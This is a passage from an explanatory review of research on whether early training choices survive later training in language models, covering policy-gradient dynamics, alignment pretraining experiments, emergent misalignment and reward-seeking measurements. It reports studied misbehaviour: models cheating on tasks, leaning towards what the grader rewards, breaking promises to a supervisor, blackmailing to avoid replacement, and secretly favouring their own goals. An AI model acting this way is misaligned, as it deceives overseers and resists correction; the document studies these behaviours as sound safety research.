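| Starting probability of cheating | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 11 |
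| 1% | 270 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 35 |

If cheating is made ten times rarer at the start, it takes nearly ten times as much training to become common under the ordinary update rule, but only about twelve extra steps under the natural policy gradient. Spending months suppressing a bad habit before reinforcement learning could therefore help a great deal or very little, depending on which update rule the training code uses.

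Real training also involves chance, because developers cannot calculate the average reward over every possible answer. Instead, they draw a few answers, score them and estimate the update. Geodesic simulated 20 such runs from the same starting point, which favoured neither of two equally good answers. The runs ended with different preferences, depending on which answer turned up in the first steps, much as in Pólya's urn. With larger samples and smaller steps, the final preferences differed less.

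With unequal rewards, sampling can help or hurt. Even if the exact gradient would have kept a model faithful for the whole run, a sampled run from the same start may still fail because the model happens to cheat early and learns from it. Sampling can also help, because a model cannot learn from a trick it never tries. If it cheats on average once in 10,000 attempts and training samples only 800, there is a 92% chance that the trick never appears. The same applies to good behaviour. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models leaned further towards a familiar action when they rarely saw a better one succeed during training.

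### When the reward cannot tell motives apart

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. One study assistant might explain a proof because that helps the student, and another because explanations tend to get good ratings. Geodesic extends its model to cover this by replacing the list of answers with a list of motives, each of which succeeds or fails with certain probabilities. An aligned and a misaligned motive succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one leads to bad behaviour in new situations.

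The same mathematics applies because each motive has an average reward and the two averages are equal, so whichever motive is more common at the start gains on the other. In Geodesic's simulations, three runs with different initial mixtures produced identical success curves throughout training, so an evaluator could not have told them apart by their training scores. Only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations.

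Geodesic offers these models as aids to intuition and says they do not prove that the same thing happens in language models. To test this directly, it proposes teaching several copies of a model a harmless quirk, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, at different initial rates, then checking whether the quirk survives reinforcement learning that neither rewards nor punishes it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) already provides some related evidence from language models, reporting that the effects of early training text weaken during post-training but persist.

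### How traits spread when nobody rewards them

A habit can also spread because it happens to accompany something useful. From 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations many also had floppy ears and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning follows an equation George Price introduced in 1970 to describe this kind of selection.

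Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the system's answers. Let $\omega$ be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Then a training step changes the average by

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega \, \Delta s]$$

The covariance is positive if answers that show the trait tend to gain probability. The second term accounts for changes in how much the same answer shows the trait, which can happen when researchers measure something inside the model. For traits in the text, such as flattery, the second term is zero because the same words are equally flattering whichever version of the model writes them.

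In the worked example, the three answers have $\omega$ values of about 1.21, 1.15 and 0.81. If only the first good answer contains flattery, the step raises the rate of flattery from 30% to 36%, although the reward does not depend on flattery. If the worthless answer also contains flattery, the rate falls from 80% to 77%.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. They gave every answer a hidden quality that determined its reward, and a trait that was correlated with the quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. Selection cannot spread a trait that no answer shows, so the starting state limits which traits can spread.

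A small language model was then trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a suggested answer, and it was rewarded only for correctness. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When a quarter or fewer were right, it learned to ignore the suggestions. The equation's estimates matched the measured change to within 0.033 on average.

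Despite its accuracy, the equation is of limited use to a designer, because calculating $\omega$ requires the probabilities after the step, so it can only explain a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a form of accounting, and say that forecasting a whole run would need further assumptions about how the policy and the traits evolve. They did find one early signal in a second language model, where they tracked 15 internal features and measured how each correlated with reward before training. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation became less active. Most of this change happened within about five steps, while the model's accuracy continued to improve.

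*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separately measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about them that have so far been mostly qualitative. If developers knew which pressure was spreading a bad trait, they could change that part of the training instead of penalising the trait itself. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as thinking about what the grader will reward.

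### A model in which variety overcomes a rare start

An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar prediction with a simpler model. In each training environment, the system either reasons about how to earn reward or relies on a task-specific skill. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score. The system improves at each approach in proportion to how often it uses that approach, and progress in one environment partly carries over to the others.

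With a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the specific skill either by working better from the start or by improving fast enough to overtake it. Adding environments strengthens whatever transfers between them. If progress in one environment carries over to each of the others at a tenth of its strength, a habit practised in 11 environments improves twice as fast as one practised in a single environment, and a habit practised in 101 improves 11 times as fast.

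*Physics of RL* finds that training on more environments can offset a low starting probability of reward-seeking. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed forms a roughly straight line, so each tenfold cut in the probability can be offset by multiplying the number of environments by about the same factor. In simulations with varied environments, the result held if reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the specific skills.

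The argument could fail at that condition. A reader of the post objected that drives tied to a particular context may make the best strategies easier to notice and learn, so variety need not favour reward-seeking. Another pointed out that the model includes no penalty for maintaining a skill. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the clean division of attempts into two types, and proposes testing them on small language models.

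### Rules that forget the start

Some update rules erase any starting difference. Suppose the company retrains the study assistant every month to predict how many full solutions a student will want per week, and the assistant then offers that number. Students want one on their own account, and each one the assistant offers makes them want half of another. If $x$ is this month's prediction, next month's is

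$$x_{\text{next}} = 1 + 0.5x$$

Over four months, an assistant that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, while one that starts at 10 goes to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. Both approach 2, the only solution of $x = 1 + 0.5x$, and their distance from it halves every month. After ten months the two copies are at about 1.998 and 2.008, too close to tell apart by their behaviour.

The starting state does not affect the value that the copies approach, but the designers' choice of rule does. If students responded more strongly, with $x_{\text{next}} = 1 + 0.8x$, both copies would approach 5. With a multiplier of exactly 1, the predictions would rise for ever and the gap between the copies would stay at 10. With a multiplier of 1.5, a gap of 1 would grow to nearly 58 after ten months.

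Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved a general version of this result. They studied predictions that change what they predict, as when a bank's credit scores affect the interest rates that borrowers pay and so their chance of defaulting. Each time, the bank fits the best model to the data that the previous model produced. The theorem uses three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
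- $\beta$ limits how sharply the slope of the error measure can change when the model or the data change.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error measure, and it must be positive so that each dataset has a single best model.

One retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this number is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same point from every start. In the study assistant, with half the squared error as the measure, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

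Perdomo and colleagues call the final point performatively stable, meaning the model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. That point need not be good in any other sense. The study assistant stops changing at two full solutions a week, even if its designers wanted none.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, doubt that institutions should aim for such a fixed point. They argue that a deployed model, its staff and the people it affects keep changing together, so the best solution changes while the institution is looking for it. Their examples include a Mexican social-services system whose interventions alter the household profiles it later processes, and an HIV care system whose outreach becomes part of the patient histories used to train its successor.

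Their objection weakens long-range forecasts more than it weakens the claim that a system forgets its starting conditions. Suppose a new examination raises the number of solutions that students want on their own account from one to three. The destination then jumps from 2 to 6, which the company could not have predicted from the old rule. But if both copies face the same change, the gap between them still halves every month, so a system's behaviour can be hard to predict even when it does not depend on how the system began.

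### Chains of learners

The starting state can also fade when each learner learns from the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain in which each person learns a language from the previous person's speech. Every learner has the same prior, a set of expectations about which languages are likely, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with what they hear. If learners choose a language at random according to the resulting probabilities, the influence of the first language gradually fades. In the long run, each language appears with a frequency equal to its prior probability.

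Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and the prior gives A a probability of 0.7. Each learner hears one word, which indicates the speaker's real language nine times out of ten. A learner who hears an A-word adopts A with probability

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95$$

and one who hears a B-word adopts A with probability 0.21. If $q$ is the chance that the current speaker uses A, these numbers give

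$$q_{\text{next}} \approx 0.28 + 0.60q$$

This rule has the same form as the study assistant's. A chain that starts with B goes from 0 to 0.28, 0.45 and 0.55, and one that starts with A goes from 1 to 0.88, 0.81 and 0.76. Both approach 0.7, the prior. Hearing more words would make each learner copy the speaker more faithfully, so the first language would fade more slowly.

The result depends on how learners choose. If each picks the more likely language, those who hear an A-word choose A and those who hear a B-word choose B, and the chain ends up using each language half the time. If the prior for A were 0.95, such learners would choose A whatever they heard, and B would disappear after one generation. An initial expectation can therefore disappear, persist in proportion or take over, depending on its strength and how learners choose.

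### Model collapse and the value of old data

Generative models form a similar chain when developers train each one on the output of its predecessor. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can destroy the variety in the original data. Rare cases disappear first, because a finite sample often misses them and the next model then has no examples of them to learn from.

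In the simplest example, 100 numbers are drawn from a bell curve, a new bell curve is fitted to them, and the process repeats with the new curve. The usual estimate of the variance, which divides by the sample size, is on average 1% too low, so the expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 generations and to below 1% after 500.

The average of the curve, by contrast, shifts a little in each generation because of sampling error, and the shifts get smaller as the spread shrinks, until the average settles. As in Pólya's urn, early chance events have the most influence on the final value. Adding up the shifts shows that this final value varies from one chain to another exactly as much as single numbers drawn from the original curve. A long chain of models therefore preserves about as much of the first dataset as one data point chosen at random.

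These calculations assume that developers discard the old data at each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens if developers keep the original data and add each model's output to it, using linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If new data replace the old, the error after 100 generations is 100 times that of the first, but if the data accumulate, it stays below about 1.64 times the first for any number of generations. This is because the output of generation $i$ makes up only about $1/i$ of the growing dataset, so it adds an error in proportion to $1/i^2$, and the sum of those terms stays below $\pi^2/6$.

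Keeping old data can also make a forgetful rule remember. Suppose the company retrains the study assistant each month on a mixture, with nine-tenths of the weight on current students and one-tenth on its original data. If the original data imply a prediction of $x_0$, the rule becomes

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.1x_0 + 0.9(1 + 0.5x)$$

A copy that began at 0 now settles at about 1.6, and one that began at 10 settles at about 3.5. The difference never disappears because the starting value enters at every update instead of once. If the tutor transcripts show good teaching, this is an easy way to preserve it, but any mistakes in the transcripts will last just as long.

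### What the models assume about real systems

Few real systems meet all the assumptions of any one model. Those that come closest differ mainly in where their new data come from and how much of their old state remains after an update.

| Model | Main assumptions | Closest real systems | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya's urn | The system gets data only where it acts, and old records never lose weight | Patrol software that learns from crimes officers discover; recommenders that count clicks on what they have shown | Residents report crimes elsewhere, and many companies discount old clicks |
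| Softmax policy gradient | A fixed list of answers with separate scores and constant rewards | A system that learns to choose from a short menu, such as hint, example or full solution | In a large network, one change of weights affects many answers |
| *Physics of RL* | Attempts fall into two types, and benefits from different environments add up | Language models trained on many kinds of task, if the assumptions hold | Nobody has yet confirmed them in large training runs |
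| Performative prediction | People respond mildly, and each retraining finds a single best model | Simple credit-scoring models that a lender refits on a schedule | Neural networks can settle on many different solutions |
| Iterated learning | Each learner shares one prior and learns only from its predecessor | Successive models of the same design, trained on each other's output | Developers add other data and change the design |
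| Model collapse | Each generation's output replaces all earlier data | Closed chains of generative models | Developers usually keep older human-written data |

Cursor's Composer model has features of several rows. It learns by reinforcement from sampled answers, as in the softmax model, and its suggestions affect what users write next, as in performative prediction. But rewards are constant in the softmax model, whereas Cursor's engineers changed Composer's reward twice to fix faults. A forecast made before either change would have been based on an outdated reward.

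Whether starting conditions last depends on how a company retrains its model as well as how often. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers a company that fits the best model from scratch each time. If the company makes only a few small changes to last month's weights, the effects of the old weights may persist long after the data that produced them are gone.

The company could estimate its own multiplier by training two copies of the assistant, one that gives full solutions in 10% of sessions and another that does so in 50%, then giving both the same monthly updates with similar groups of students. If the gap falls from 40 percentage points to 20 and then 10, the effect of the starting state is halving each month. If the gap holds steady or widens, the company should take more care over the starting state. But a short trial can miss a slow change. In the cheating example, a model that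 starts with a 0.1% chance of cheating reaches only about 0.104% after 100 steps, but about 2,400 steps later it cheats half the time.

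## Training experiments on whether early choices survive later training

To test whether early choices survive later training in language models, researchers usually vary one early choice, such as a small share of the pretraining text, keep the later training identical and compare the finished models. The trial proposed for the study assistant uses the same design.

Besides reinforcement learning, later training can include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

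### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

Geodesic's *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves as an AI assistant. The team trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on roughly 550 billion tokens. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most documents about AI removed. For the other two, the team added synthetic news stories, film plots and research papers, about 1% of the total. AI systems misbehaved in the text added for one version and behaved well in the text added for the other.

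The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. Geodesic kept the other 1,503 out of them to see whether any effect would generalise. Before post-training, the four versions chose the misaligned action at these rates:

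| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A coin toss would score 50%, so the highest rates may reflect little more than guessing.

All four versions then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the test included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on stories of well-behaved AI.

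After post-training, the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Geodesic suggests that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The good stories also worked when they were added only late in training. A model that was given them throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for a model that was given them only in the last 1% of training before post-training.

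### An effect that standard tests missed

In Geodesic's simulations of hidden motives, runs with identical scores behaved differently later. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found a comparable effect in real language models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026). They split a partly trained model with one billion parameters, which had seen 49 billion tokens, into six branches. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens from a single source: one of two kinds of web text, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and criticised them.

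Every branch then had the same fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests, after which the branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability. DPO aimed at general helpfulness then eroded refusal as a side effect. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the branch with ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the safety branch, which had started no higher. Most of the other sources gave little or no protection. The writing about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the model was probably not just copying phrases.

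The result also appeared under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch.

To test whether order mattered, the team trained two branches on the same safety text and the same web text, but in opposite orders. Under DPO, the branch trained on the safety text last lost about 3, 25 and 35 points on three sets of harmful requests, while the branch trained on it first lost 13, 44 and 51.

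The protection was also smaller when more training had come before. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion others, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure varied so much between runs that the true effect could easily have been zero. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and an automated classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety text had therefore preserved a general habit of refusing more than it had preserved an ability to recognise danger.

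### Values introduced from the first token

Safety text worked best at the end in that experiment, but Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found advantages in starting at the beginning. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the future assistant, and had another model write short comments from that assistant's point of view on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only during midtraining. Both groups had the same comments and the same later fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

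The team tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report or hide them. The models that saw the comments from the start chose the risky option less often than those that saw them only in midtraining. The gap was about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

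Starting early brought no such advantage against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests. The midtraining-only models resisted them as well or slightly better. This helps reconcile the study with that of Lu and colleagues, who measured only refusal. Refusal may depend mainly on recent training, while choices in unfamiliar dilemmas may draw on tendencies that take longer to form.

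The early values influenced the model's answers to the dilemmas only if the fine-tuning conversations were in the same voice as the comments. Minder and colleagues call this link between a character learned in pretraining and the finished assistant "persona binding". In one test, they removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. A model that had seen the comments from the start still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, whereas a model that had not seen them never did.

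The team then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Every model became less aligned, but those that had started early still did better on values than the others. On one jailbreak test, the attackers' success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought it back to about 2%. Keeping old data had a similar benefit in the models of the previous section.

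### Returning towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why later training can be so fragile. They treat training as compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model has limited capacity, and the larger of two datasets gets most of it. If $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is how far some new training pulls the model away from it, the theory predicts that

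$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta_i \approx \text{the same value for every } i$$

This resembles Hooke's law for springs joined end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a small amount of unrelated training should pull the model about a thousand times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining data. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, and the team calls this assumption the main theoretical limitation.

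To test the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on three datasets and saved copies at successive stages. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, but the difference was always less than 0.1 and in one case only 0.0002. The error may have been lower simply because the earlier answers were easier to imitate.

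In a second experiment, the team first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more good examples behaved better at the start of the second stage, but their behaviour then worsened faster before the decline slowed. The initial decline was steeper in larger models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. Because the second set of examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, the decline alone does not show that the models were returning to what they had learned in pretraining.

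### The same stories in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reused Geodesic's synthetic documents to train a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the stories.

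On Geodesic's own two-choice scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In ordinary chats, the copies trained on good and bad stories behaved about equally well on most tests. The copy trained on bad stories did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, while the copy trained on good stories was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

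Both copies trained on stories did at least as well in the chats as the copy trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment may have made the subject more prominent, whatever the AI in the story did. Scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, which had a larger effect than the choice of stories.

An early effect can also fade after much less training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens and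 the conversations only 0.19 million.

### Reinforcement learning that improves behaviour

If later training can undo good early influences, it can presumably also correct bad ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested this at OpenAI by using reinforcement learning to train two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One trained only on standard tasks, while the other used 5% of its computing for realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

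On new conversations of the same kind, the standard model scored 0.406 on average and the model with the extra training scored 0.607. More importantly, the model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 separate tests on topics such as deception, cheating and medical advice. Thirty of these improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on three tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also limited the special 5% to conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on programming tasks. Late training can therefore change behaviour well beyond the situations it covers, at least when the standard training runs alongside it.

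### Reinforcement learning that favours the grader

A model can also score better because it has learned what its grader rewards. The grader is the usually automatic process that scores answers during training. As in Geodesic's simulations of hidden motives, scores alone cannot distinguish such a model from one that serves users, unless the grader rewards something different from what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

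They used four snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained both on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the copies then used double quotation marks, the model's lean towards the grader is

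$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The logarithms keep the measure useful when a model already uses one style almost all the time. A positive result means the copies followed the grader more than the leadership.

The researchers repeated this for three coding styles and for every pair among four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the lean towards the grader grew from early to late snapshots. Results changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later models were simply better at absorbing the documents, because that should have affected every pair.

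In the clearest example, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Lean towards the grader ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
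| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary test under those conditions would have made it look like an improvement. The trend was weaker on two of the four main coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why.

Their result makes the gains from rewarding beneficial traits harder to interpret, though it need not contradict them, since the two training runs rewarded different things. A model that had learned to recognise what graders like would also do well on many tests of good behaviour. Making two copies of the beneficial-trait model and giving them opposite beliefs about the grader would help to show whether it had learned the traits or what graders like.

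### A narrow change with broad effects

Later training on a narrow task can also damage a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by giving harmful advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reproduced the effect in four models with three narrow datasets. Between 17% and 35% of the resulting answers were misaligned, whereas models fine-tuned on matching harmless data rarely gave misaligned answers.

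A common explanation starts with pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the assistant towards that character. The paper adds that the training may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. In the four models of *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, internal features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, which fits the proposed shift in character.

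If that is right, the late change has such wide effects because early training had already prepared the character. In *Alignment Pretraining*, however, stories of well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, although this explanation suggests they might offer some protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, their model declined much less on tests unrelated to health than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the protection could have come from reinforcement learning in general.

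### Changing the order of two goals

Language models take too long to train for anyone to try every order of the training stages. Brown and Young (2026) did so on a much smaller scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that find objects in a maze. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents each learned to reach one object, and 96 copies of these agents then learned to reach a second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

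The researchers then placed each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never seen, and ran 100 trials per pair. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, estimated from three-quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

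After the second stage, the agent still placed some value on features from the first goal, even if the second goal did not share them. If the goals did share a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses can succeed in the second stage by continuing to look for crosses, so it gains little by learning to value black. Reversing the order of the goals could considerably change the agent's final preferences. Learning in the softmax model similarly slows once the system earns nearly full reward.

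Brown and Young also built a simple model of this process, which represents an agent's values as a few numbers and adjusts them step by step in whatever direction would earn more reward on the current goal. After fitting, the model predicted the agents' choices well from their training history alone, including for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to. Designers need this kind of forecast at the concept stage, but a language model has far more possible goals than the twelve coloured shapes in this experiment.

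### Running the same recipe twice

Training twice with the same recipe may give quite different results, because the initial weights and the order of the data depend on a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Any comparison between two recipes assumes that this variation is small.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on tests of language and knowledge was similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

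Individual answers varied much more. The team measured agreement between two models by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. On four-option questions, where chance agreement is about 25%, this means that two models trained with the same recipe and similar in accuracy give the same answer only about 63% of the time.

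Fine-tuning adds its own variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared recipes using one run of each until the team repeated one recipe with different seeds. The scores varied about twice as much as the usual margin of error implied, because that margin covers only the choice of test questions.

Measures of alignment can vary even more. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models with known faults to agree with their own answers. One version of this training reduced cheating by 27.7 points on average, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points, and cheating increased in roughly a fifth of the runs.

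Most of the experiments on early data were repeated only a few times or not at all. Geodesic could not afford to repeat its pretraining, and cites van der Wal and colleagues' finding that language models are stable across seeds as some reassurance. But that study mainly measured accuracy, which can stay the same while answers to particular questions change. The 25-point gap after post-training is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point difference between adding the stories throughout and adding them at the end could easily be noise. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for fine-tuning and DPO, which makes their main result more secure, but they did not vary the seed for the final stretch of pretraining.

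### Why the results conflict

The five experiments with early documents differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Early difference | Later training | Test | Did the difference last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Stories about AI, about 1% of the text | Fine-tuning and DPO | Two-choice scenarios | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Safety text, from 1% down to 0.01% of earlier training | Fine-tuning, then DPO or reinforcement learning on arithmetic | Refusal of harmful requests | Yes at 1%, hardly at 0.01% |
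| Minder and colleagues | Comments on 10% of documents, from the start or only at the end | Fine-tuning | Multiple-choice questions and jailbreaks | Yes for values, no advantage against jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of stories about AI | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning | Two-choice scenarios, chats and agent tasks | Mainly on the two-choice scenarios |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 3,000 documents on compassion | 5,000 unrelated examples | Written answers about animal welfare | No |

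The choice of test explains part of the conflict between Geodesic's and OpenAI's results. OpenAI found the expected differences on Geodesic's scenarios but not in chats or agent tasks. Minder and colleagues found an effect on unfamiliar dilemmas, but those were also two-choice questions. The researchers scored answers by the probability the model assigned to each option, because their small models often avoided choosing when they could write freely. An early influence may be much easier to detect when a model picks from a list than when it reasons at length about a real task.

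The amount of early text probably matters too. OpenAI did not mix its stories into all of pretraining, and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few. If its model had already seen 3.4 trillion tokens, the stories would have added 0.01%, the share at which Lu and colleagues found almost no protection. But a small share can still have a large effect, as it did when Geodesic added its stories only in midtraining and they made up about 0.1% of all the text.

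Model size is a less convincing explanation. Ji and colleagues found that larger models reverted to their earlier behaviour faster, and Minder and colleagues found that the benefit of starting early grew with scale, so early training should matter more in OpenAI's larger model. But Minder and colleagues increased model size and training data together, so they cannot say which caused the increase. Whether these trends continue in much larger models is a separate question.

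The most obvious remaining difference is the later training. Geodesic used no reinforcement learning, and Lu and colleagues used it only on narrow arithmetic tasks. OpenAI's was broader and aimed at reasoning, which may have replaced more of what the models had learned from the stories. Testing this would require varying the share of early text and the amount of reinforcement learning separately, with several seeds for each combination. At Geodesic's scale, pretraining one model takes about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so three shares with three seeds each would take about 180,000 hours before any reinforcement learning. Adding the text only in midtraining would take far less computing time, because all the versions with the same seed could share most of their pretraining.

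## Experiments with AI agents that keep learning after release

The language models in those experiments changed only when researchers trained them. An agent can also change while its weights stay fixed. Most agents consist of a language model and a surrounding program that runs the model's commands and saves files. By writing to a file, the agent can affect every later task in which it reads that file, so it carries out part of the update rule $U$ itself.

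The files include memories, which are notes on past tasks that the agent looks up when a new task resembles an old one. Skills are procedures or short programs that the agent worked out once and can run again. A workflow is the order of steps the agent follows, such as drafting three answers and picking the best. Many agents also keep a file of standing instructions, which they read before every task.

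### From an insurance form to a dinner message

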